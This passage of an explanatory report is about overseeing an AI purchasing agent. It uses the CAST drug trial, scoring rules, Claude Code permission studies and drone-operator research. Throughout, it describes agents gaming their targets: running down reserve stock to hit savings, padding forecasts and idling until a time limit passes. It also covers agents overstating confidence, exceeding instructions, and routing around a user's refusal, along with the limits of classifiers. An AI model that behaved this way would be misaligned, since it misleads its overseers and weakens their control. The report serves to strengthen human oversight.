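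She would then need to open a few. Suppose the summary contains 40 statements and 4 are wrong. If she checks 5 at random, she has a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and if she checks 10, the chance is 70 per cent. These spot checks test only the statements in the summary. To look for omissions, she has to start from the records, for instance by choosing three products from the warehouse count and checking whether the summary includes what happened to them.

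## Plans and forecasts as a test: the CAST heart-drug trial

The director can use the forecasts in a renewal report to test the agent. Medical researchers test treatments in a similar way, by writing down beforehand what they will measure and what result would make them stop. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, this practice showed that doctors had been choosing drugs for meeting the wrong target.

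### Drugs that met their target

People who survive a heart attack often have extra, early heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors began to suppress these beats with two drugs, encainide and flecainide, and many believed this would save lives. DeMets and Friedman point out in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that earlier trials of such drugs had not shown this benefit. A 1989 editorial by the cardiologist James Maloney, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 people in the US were taking one of these drugs.

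The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial of encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent could continue. The investigators then randomly assigned each remaining patient to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, records that a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. By then the trial had dropped encainide and flecainide because more patients were dying on them than on placebo.

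| Count | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests, 1989 | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths and resuscitated cardiac arrests, 1991 | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

*Results from the 1989 and 1991 papers, after an average of ten months of follow-up.*

Journal Watch, which summarises medical papers, describes everyone in the last row as having died, but the table that DeMets and Friedman reproduce includes eight people whom doctors resuscitated.

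An ordinary doctor could not have noticed the difference. At these rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.6 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.5 with them. Heart patients sometimes die anyway, and the heart recordings of those on the drugs looked better. The investigators detected the harm only because they counted deaths as well as heartbeats and had a similar group on placebo for comparison.

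The hospital group could copy both features. If the agent bought for half of its hospitals and human buyers for the rest, the director could compare reserve stock, late deliveries and complaints between the two halves. She would also avoid selecting hospitals the way CAST's opening phase selected patients, by admitting only those whose drug had met its target. A rule that extended the agent to any hospital where it had cut the bill by 10 per cent might favour the hospitals where it had run down the most stock.

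*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* presents another explanation, from the philosopher Holman, who sees the case as an example of massive bias from the drug industry's financial interests. Maloney's editorial gives this some support, noting that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' tendency to cause arrhythmias. Both explanations may be true. A company that sells purchasing agents would likewise prefer customers to judge the agents by savings, so the hospital group has a reason to choose its own measures.

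### The monitoring board

CAST's protocol, the document that fixed the trial's design before it started, set the number of patients at 4,400, made death from arrhythmia the main outcome and specified the statistical test. A monitoring board independent of the investigators and the manufacturers would review the results twice a year.

The investigators had planned to test only whether the drugs helped, because they did not aim to prove harm. When the board first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began, it asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm, a level of excess deaths at which it would consider stopping the trial. It called this boundary advisory so that it could use its own judgement. A hospital director who checks only whether the agent has reached its savings target is following the investigators' original design, and needs a second threshold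 for bad results.

In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on "Drug X" and 19 among 571 on "Drug Y", but it didn't know which was the placebo. Because there were so few deaths and the trial was meant to study long-term use, the board made no recommendation and left the labels coded. The trial's coordinating centre kept checking the figures monthly and raised the alarm in January 1989. The board learned which group was which in a special call on 2 March, asked for more checks and recommended stopping the two drugs at its meeting in April.

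CAST therefore combined scheduled reviews with one that an event triggered. Trials still do this. The 2026 protocol *Convergent Hybrid Ablation Versus Catheter Ablation in Patients With Persistent Atrial Fibrillation* schedules a yearly board review, with extra meetings if safety concerns arise. But such boards don't grant renewals in the sense used here, because a trial continues unless someone stops it. Boards also usually have only an advisory role. According to teaching slides from the University of Washington, the sponsor makes the final decision and almost always accepts the board's recommendation.

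Other trials besides CAST have needed a board like this. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, by DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, presents nine trials in which a treatment appeared to do harm. Eight of them ended early.

### Why repeated looks need stricter limits

Repeatedly checking results creates a statistical problem. Researchers commonly measure the difference between two groups in standard errors and call the result *z*. A standard error is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. If a treatment does nothing, *z* will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5 per cent of trials, and many researchers use these values as their threshold for a real effect.

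If a board applies the same threshold at every meeting, more meetings make a false alarm more likely. The probability of at least one rises to 8.3 per cent with two equally spaced looks, about 14 per cent with five, and about 19 per cent with ten. Each look at a trial includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. If five looks used entirely separate data, the probability would be 23 per cent.

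The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a correction in 1979 that demands very strong evidence early and relaxes as data accumulate. For look *k* out of *K*, the threshold is

*z* = *C*√(*K*/*k*)

where *C* is chosen to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. For five looks, *C* is 2.04.

| Look | Threshold for *z* | Chance of passing it at this look alone if there is no effect |
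|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

*O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for five equally spaced looks.*

The last threshold is only slightly above 1.96, so the board gives up very little for the right to look early.

Limits this strict suit claims of benefit better than signs of harm, as a rough calculation for CAST shows. If the drugs made no difference, each death would be equally likely to occur in either group, and *z* would be about the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of the total deaths. With 33 deaths in one group and 9 in the other, *z* is 24/√42, or 3.7. Only about 15 per cent of the expected deaths had occurred, and an O'Brien-Fleming boundary at that point would be above 5, so the board would have had to wait. CAST's actual boundary must have been less strict early on,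 because the results crossed it.

The hospital group can make the same distinction. Waiting another quarter to be sure the savings are real would do very little harm, but waiting that long to be sure the reserve is shrinking could leave a ward without saline.

CAST's boundaries came from a method that DeMets had devised with Gordon Lan. The method treats the permitted chance of a false alarm as an allowance that the board uses up as deaths accumulate, so the board doesn't have to fix its meeting dates in advance. A principal who combines scheduled and event-triggered reviews needs this flexibility.

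No boundary can correct for late data. In retrospect, the 3 and 19 deaths counted in September 1988 would have crossed CAST's boundary for harm. Staff later added deaths that clinics had been slow to report, which raised the figures for that date to 10 and 22. Those would not have crossed the boundary, and by the rough formula, *z* falls from 3.4 to 2.1. If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have been right about the drugs, but its evidence would have weakened as the late reports arrived. The hospital's director should likewise check how old a stock count is before acting on it.

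### Scoring an agent's forecasts

Suppose the hospital's agent forecasts each month's saving as a range meant to contain the actual figure 80 per cent of the time. If its ranges are sound, it will miss 2.4 times a year on average. If the misses are also independent, it will miss four or more times in 21 per cent of years, five or more in 7 per cent and six or more in 2 per cent. Six misses in a year would therefore be good evidence that the ranges are too narrow or the agent doesn't understand its work.

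This test is slow and fairly weak. An agent whose ranges hold only half the time will reach six misses in 61 per cent of years, so about four such agents in ten would pass. A quicker rule has the problem of repeated looks. If the director stops the agent whenever it misses two months in a row, she will stop 32 per cent of sound agents within a year. Misses may also share a cause, such as a rise in glove prices from March to August, in which case six misses are much weaker evidence than six independent ones.

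A more basic limitation of the savings forecasts in the hospital is that they would come true, because the agent knows how to cut the bill and can predict the cut. As in CAST, the useful forecasts are about things outside the target. The reserve stock fell from 30 days to 6 between January and March, or about 8 days a month. If the director had asked for a stock forecast on 1 January, a well-informed agent would have predicted 22 days at the end of January, 14 at the end of February and 6 at the end of March, and she could have objected before the agent placed an order.

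That agent would also have scored perfectly while emptying the store room. Accurate forecasts show that an agent understands the consequences of its plan, but the director still has to decide whether she wants them. If the agent had instead forecast a steady 30 days, the January count would have shown that it was off by 8 days and given her a reason to investigate. She learns something from either forecast, provided someone other than the agent counts the stock.

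### Padded forecasts and wide ranges

If renewal depends on a score, the agent has a reason to make forecasts that are easy to meet. A count of misses is an especially poor score, because a forecast that next month's saving will be between nothing and £3 million is always right.

A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what it really believes. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the group will reach its 10 per cent target this quarter, the Brier score is one example. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a lower score is better. If the agent believes the chance is 70 per cent and states *p*, its expected penalty is

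0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*²

This is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30. Without the squaring, the penalty would be 0.42 for an honest forecast and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so a small and reasonable-looking change would reward exaggeration.

A similar rule exists for ranges. For an 80 per cent range, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Raising the top of the range by £1 adds £1 to the penalty but saves £10 if the result is higher still, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a higher result is above 10 per cent. The same is true at the bottom, so the agent does best to give an honest 80 per cent range, with a 10 per cent chance of a result beyond each end. If that range is £280,000 to £380,000, and the 20 per cent of results that fall outside it miss by an average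 of £30,000, the expected penalty is £160,000. The range from nothing to £3 million has a penalty of £3 million every month.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *BAGEN*, where they trained a small model to forecast how much more text it would have to produce to finish a puzzle. When the training examples used narrow ranges, the model's forecasts contained the true figure 26 per cent of the time. Training on wide ranges raised this to more than 90 per cent, but the middle of the forecast range was typically wrong by 170 per cent.

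Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster can't influence the result, but a purchasing agent can. It could forecast a saving of £200,000, reach it by the twentieth and stop looking for better prices. The forecast would score well under every scoring rule. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, found something similar when they asked agents to work on a task for a set time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose records they could classify, it appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was nearly up or had passed. They don't treat this as an attempt to evade monitoring, and the agent may have taken the instruction literally, but meeting the target was still a poor measure of work done.

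The director can limit such padding by comparing the agent's forecasts with one it didn't make, such as last year's figures or a buyer's estimate. Even a simple comparison can be hard to beat. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured how well a small agent's confidence at each step separated successful attempts at a task from failed ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the agent scored 0.65. A rule that lowered the confidence estimate with each step, based only on the number of steps taken, scored 0.75.

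### How well agents forecast their own work

Recent tests suggest that a director should expect large errors, and that their direction will depend on what she asks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks and asked other copies of the same model how likely each attempt was to succeed. Copies of GPT-5.2 Codex that had seen the finished work put the chance of success at 73 per cent on average, but 35 per cent of the attempts succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77 and 22 per cent, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61 and 27 per cent.

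With enough past forecasts, the director could learn to read 73 per cent as 35. This would correct the average, but she still could not tell which attempts would fail, because the copies gave successes and failures similar ratings. Asking the copies to look for faults before giving a probability reduced the share of failed attempts that they rated at 70 per cent or more from 72 to 45 per cent. GPT, though, merely lowered every estimate by about the same amount. Gemini and Claude became somewhat better at separating good work from bad, but with only 100 tasks this may have been chance.

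Agents also misjudge their costs, and usually underestimate them. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked models to predict how much text they would process on a programming task, an amount that largely determines the cost. All the models guessed too low, and the correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39. Costs are hard to predict partly because they vary by chance. The most expensive of four runs at the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so even a perfect forecaster would have to give a wide range.

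Lin and colleagues' test is the closest to the hospital case. In a simulated warehouse based on real business data, agents bought and allocated stock over 24 weeks, within limits on money, time and space. At each stage the researchers asked the agents to estimate a range for the resources they still needed. When the goal was achievable, the ranges contained the true figure from 17 per cent of the time for the two weakest models to 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the misses were optimistic. The agents forecast the use of warehouse space better than a straight-line projection did, but they often forecast cost no better than such a projection, which a director could make herself on a spreadsheet.

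Forecasts of running time, by contrast, tend to be too high. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that three leading models of 2026, tested on 222 tasks, made forecasts that were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, mostly too high. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, had found that earlier models' forecasts were four to seven times too long. A single correction for optimism would therefore make some of an agent's forecasts worse, so the director has to keep a separate record for each quantity.

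An agent's forecasts do not reliably improve as it works. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' confidence usually fell during a task, by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that most OpenAI models became slightly better at predicting success as they worked, while Claude models became worse and more overconfident. Lin and colleagues found that agents that would go on to fail still called the goal achievable more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of their budget.

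An agent's admission of failure was more informative. Lin and colleagues simulated stopping an agent as soon as it called its task impossible. This saved 28 to 64 per cent of the text that failed runs would have used, and lowered success rates by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The director should probably act quickly when an agent forecasts failure and give little weight to a forecast of success. Apart from the timing test, most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, so she would need to measure her own agent.

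### When leaving the plan is good judgement

A good decision can make an agent miss its forecast. Suppose the agent has forecast a saving of about £330,000 for May, and then the catheter factory in the earlier example shuts. The agent buys twelve weeks of catheters at a high price and saves only £150,000. The director would be glad to have the catheters. If she renewed the agent's mandate only when its forecasts came true, it would have a reason to stick to January's plan and let the catheters run out.

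Trials deal with this by separating changes researchers make before they see the results from changes they make afterwards. The agent can do the same by recording a new forecast, with the reason, on the day the factory shuts. The director keeps both forecasts and checks the reason against something the agent didn't write, such as the manufacturer's notice. An explanation that first appears in June, after the poor saving is known, deserves more suspicion. She should also score the original forecasts separately, because otherwise an agent could look accurate by revising each one on the last day of the month.

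The change must also stay within the mandate. A three-year contract to secure catheters, for instance, may need the director's approval first.

CAST's protocol called for comparing all three drugs together with placebo, but in April 1989 the board judged encainide and flecainide separately, because few patients had taken moricizine and its early results were slightly favourable. The board let the moricizine trial continue under a new design. In CAST, every patient in the opening phase had received a drug, so nobody could tell whether the first doses were dangerous. The new trial gave some patients a placebo during its two-week opening phase. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly in that phase, and the board stopped the trial.

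The decision to continue with moricizine was reasonable given the evidence in 1989, but it exposed more patients to a drug that proved harmful. The board limited the damage by adding a comparison where there had been none and by continuing to meet. A director who accepts the agent's explanation for a missed forecast can similarly limit the damage by approving the new plan for one month instead of three and asking for a count of whatever the change affects.

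## When approval becomes a habit: permission prompts in Claude Code

Continuing to meet lets a board or a director limit damage only if they still read what they approve. Approval fatigue makes that less likely, and some of the best measurements of it come from Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Hundreds of requests a day

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic announced a new way of handling permissions in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At the time, Claude Code asked by default before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). A user could approve the request, refuse it, or create an allow-rule that let similar commands run without asking. Users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the company put the figure at 97 per cent, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

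Many users also avoided the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed any code in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because Python code can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Allow-rules don't expire, so commands covered by a rule written in June still run without a prompt in December.

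The prompts were also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorizes everything in the script.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of all requests. A reviewer who refuses 3 per cent at random has a lower approval rate, 97 per cent, but on average also approves 97 per cent of the dangerous requests. Telling the two reviewers apart requires testing them on requests whose right answers are already known.

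### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

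The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier checks actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate stayed the same however long the session ran.

These testers would have added very little as a second check behind the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

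Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. They may have cared less than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as working faster. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

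Anthropic's evidence from real use also favours auto mode over manual approval. Among sessions its safety system had flagged in May and June, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

The classifier's 89 per cent depends heavily on which commands the testers saw. In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which presents a rival system called CAPER, used harder cases. On one set of dangerous tasks, 62.7 per cent ended in harm with Claude Code's built-in classifier, and 6.9 per cent with CAPER. CAPER's approving model receives a report of each command's effects. Adding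 that report reduced the share of harmless commands resembling dangerous ones that the model blocked from 61.8 per cent to 1.0 per cent. CAPER's developers have an interest in the comparison with Claude Code, but the last result compares one model with and without the report. It suggests that a reviewer who sees only the request will either miss harm or refuse too much.

### Careful people who still click "approve"

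Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to prevent the habit. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of everyone else, which is not a reliable difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent) than those who knew of none (43 per cent). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and face more prompts.

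For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

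Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Likewise, if the hospital's director has renewed the agent's mandate four quarters in a row, that is poor evidence that she would be happy with a two-year term.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. Another interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A director who rejects three-year contracts should therefore say whether she objects to their length or to leaving the old suppliers. Otherwise the agent may sign three one-year contracts in a row.

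### Rules written in advance

People might do better if they decided what to allow before the agent started asking. Yan (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

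One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when asked |
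|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Decided on actions an AI model referred | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote rules beforehand | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

*Results from Yan's experiment. "Excess actions" are the seven that went beyond the assigned tasks.*

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest excess actions, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. They approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. Every action involving private information was excess, so "never" would have blocked only excess actions in that category, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

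People also changed their minds when the request came. Participants in this group received 56 requests for excess actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. In the second group, the AI model correctly referred all seven excess actions to participants, who approved nearly half of them. So even when an event trigger fires on the right occasions, people may still approve excess actions.

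Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant might have wanted the $12 travel insurance, and nobody was spending their own money. Yan also recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, which broke the random assignment. Among the participants recruited before that, the gap between this group and the one that decided on every action was 25 percentage points, compared with 20 among all participants, but only 16 of these earlier participants had written rules. The approval rates in the last column don't show that writing rules makes people lenient, because people in the third group saw only the requests they had chosen to see.

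A mandate that tells the director to "review reserve stock in March" works like an "ask" rule, because she has to decide again when the savings look good and she is busy. With a rule that ends the agent's authority if the reserve falls below 20 days, the decision is made in January, much as CAST's board set its boundary for harm before it saw any deaths. She could still overrule it, but she would have to do so openly.

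### From single commands to whole mandates

A renewal is much rarer than a permission prompt and covers far more, so these results may not carry over directly. The nearest evidence in Claude Code comes from plan mode, where Claude studies a project and proposes changes without editing the code, and the user decides whether it should go ahead. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests.

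That is encouraging, because people evidently do push back on some larger decisions. But Anthropic's product documentation, *permission modes*, lists only one way to refuse a plan, "No, keep planning", so rejections include every case in which the user liked the idea but wanted a detail changed. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little, since no work on it has begun, whereas refusing a renewal may mean stopping an agent that wards depend on. And the 39 per cent figure does not measure how often users catch bad plans, because nobody has counted how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad ones users approved.

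The hospital group can still make refusal easy, as Claude Code does. If the director can only renew for a quarter or stop the purchasing, she will be reluctant to stop it. She should also be able to send the proposal back, with the agent limited to routine orders until a revised one arrives.

Fewer decisions would leave more time for each. If the director spent one minute on each of the agent's 60 daily orders, she would spend 365 hours a year on them without ever looking at the store room. Twelve monthly reviews of four hours each would take 48 hours. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When a filter sent this reviewer all 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64 per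 cent of the actions, that share fell to 42 per cent, including those the filter wrongly allowed. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and nobody has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers.

Spacing decisions out won't prevent every kind of habit. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8 per cent said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. That is sensible if the agent's record covers the danger in question, but the director can't tell from a quiet spring whether the hospital has enough saline for a bad winter. She can also miss a bad part of a large decision when the rest is good. She could approve new suppliers, long contracts and the order limit separately, which would give her three decisions a month for each agent, or about three a day if she has thirty agents.

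### Making the reviewer write something

Requiring a written reason for each renewal might also help, but none of these studies tested it. The closest finding is from Wu and colleagues, whose respondents were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without scrutiny if they inspected "diffs", which show exactly what has changed in a file. The reason may simply be that careful people do both, but a diff does give the reviewer something concrete to check.

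A written reason helps only if the director has to look at the evidence to write it. Otherwise she could paste "savings on target, no concerns" into the form every quarter. A better form would ask for the largest change outside the savings figure, the record that shows it, and the result that would make her refuse next time. If she wrote in January that she would refuse below 20 days of reserve stock, and the hospital has 6 days in March, she has to refuse or explain why she didn't. The agent shouldn't draft these answers, and somebody should occasionally compare them, because the same sentence four times in a row suggests habit.

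This is practical because renewals are rare. Writing for ten minutes at each monthly review takes two hours a year, but doing so for every order would take 3,650.

### Planting faults to measure the catch rate

Airports check their baggage screeners with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then reveals that it was a test. Anthropic applied the same idea by planting its dangerous prompt once for each tester.

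At the hospital, someone outside the purchasing team could test the director with a false renewal report, which might call a three-year contract a trial or leave out the stock count. After she decides, but before her decision takes effect, the tester tells her about the fault and gives her the true report. Most of the reports she sees must be genuine, and the group has to count how often she refuses those without good reason, because a director who refused everything would catch every planted fault.

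A screener sees hundreds of bags in a shift, but a director may see only twelve reports a year. If she gets four planted faults in a year and catches two, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. With 40 planted faults and 20 catches, the range narrows to between 34 and 66 per cent. The group could reach 40 by pooling results from several directors, or by having one director work through a stack of old reports in an afternoon. The second method is quicker but probably overstates her catch rate, since she knows it is a test and has no other work to do.

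Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. But the director might mistake a real fault for a test, so she has to treat every fault as real until someone tells her otherwise.

The tester can plant only the faults they have thought of, so the head of stores should write some of the tests. If several directors miss the same fault, the report probably makes it hard to see.

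### What a classifier can and cannot settle

Auto mode spares users most individual permission decisions, and it is now the default for ordinary terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan. Its classifier mainly checks whether an action is harmful and whether it goes beyond what the user asked for. According to Anthropic's March account, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

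The classifier does worse on the second question. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user might say "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Under the current documentation, an approval must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and it normally covers one action. A renewal could follow the same rule, so that "carry on as before" would not extend a power to sign long contracts.

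Neither question would have protected the hospital's reserve stock, because the classifier can't check an order that the agent never places. A better classifier with access to the warehouse count could detect the fall and alert the director, which would make a useful event trigger. But it would still compare the agent's work with what she wrote in January. The director herself has to decide whether she still wants a 10 per cent cut, now that she knows how it affects the reserve stock.

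Anthropic recommends auto mode for tasks where the user trusts "the general direction", and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which gives the user fewer chances to reconsider the task. Auto mode pauses and permission prompts resume after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, but not after a set time. An agent that never did anything the classifier would block could therefore work under the same instruction for months, unless its mandate had its own end date.

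## One person supervising many agents: studies of drone operators

If every mandate has an end date, someone has to review each one. If the hospital's director spends 45 minutes a week renewing each of her thirty agents, renewals take 22.5 hours of her week. Researchers who study robots and drones have long asked how many machines one person can supervise, and one early answer was a short formula.

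### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can control at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

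A robot that can run alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of help takes up a fifth of a person's time, so one person can run five of them (8/2 + 1).

A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the person would be worse off. They also point out that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

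If the director spends 45 minutes reviewing each agent once per 37.5-hour week, the neglect time is 36.75 working hours and the formula gives a fan-out of 50 agents. Supervising 30 seems manageable by that standard, but a director with 50 would spend the whole week renewing mandates.

The answer also depends on how she measures performance. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can seem to be approaching its target while it heads into a dead end. The hospital's agent could run unattended all year if she measured only savings. But reserve stock fell from 30 days to 6 in a quarter, so by that measure the agent would drop below a 20-day minimum in about five weeks.

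*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can work alone and the time its operator thinks it can. In a study with human operators, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots one operator could supervise. The larger the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's ability, the further the actual number fell below the maximum. The term of a mandate is also an estimate of how long an agent can work alone, and a good savings report will tend to lengthen it.

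### Twelve operators with four drones each

The formula works only if robots need help one at a time. An operator with five of the robots described above is busy every minute. If two need help at once, one has to wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds this waiting to the formula.

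fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot waits two minutes on average, the fan-out falls from five to three.

In an experiment to measure the waiting, twelve people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones that had to attack a set of targets within fixed time windows. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened, which was 7 times in an easier half-hour session and 13 times in a harder one. Three people used a table of times, three used a coloured timeline, and three used a timeline with suggestions for avoiding busy periods. For the other three, the drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

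Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed help, compared with 35 seconds in a queue while the operator was busy with another drone. Including these waits lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. Even with automatic firing, it fell by 36 per cent. Operators who received suggestions became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and were not effectively controlling even their four drones. The exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each display.

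Scheduled renewal helps with the main cause of delay, because the director reviews each agent on a set date whether or not she has noticed a problem. But this happens only once a term. Event triggers cover the time in between, but they can cause queues. If a supplier replaces the model behind all thirty agents, the director has 22.5 hours of reviews to do at once.

### From one vehicle to twelve

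Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared earlier simulations and found that the number of vehicles one operator could control depended heavily on how much of the work was automated.

| Vehicles | What the automation did | Most that one person managed |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Kept the drone in stable flight | 1 |
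| Small drones | Also followed a route, or sounded alerts | 2 |
| Drones, including attack drones | Mostly proposed routes and actions for approval | 4 to 5 |
| Search munitions | Navigated and coordinated with each other | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Changed routes unless the controller objected | 11 |
| Cruise missiles | Navigated alone; the operator approved new targets | 12 |

*Results of simulations, from the comparison by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues.*

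In the missile experiment, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and they performed significantly worse with 16. In most of the other studies, "managed" means only that expert observers thought the operator was doing acceptably. When the researchers counted missed targets and delays as penalties in a model of attack drones, the best number of drones per operator was two to four, and performance became significantly worse beyond about five.

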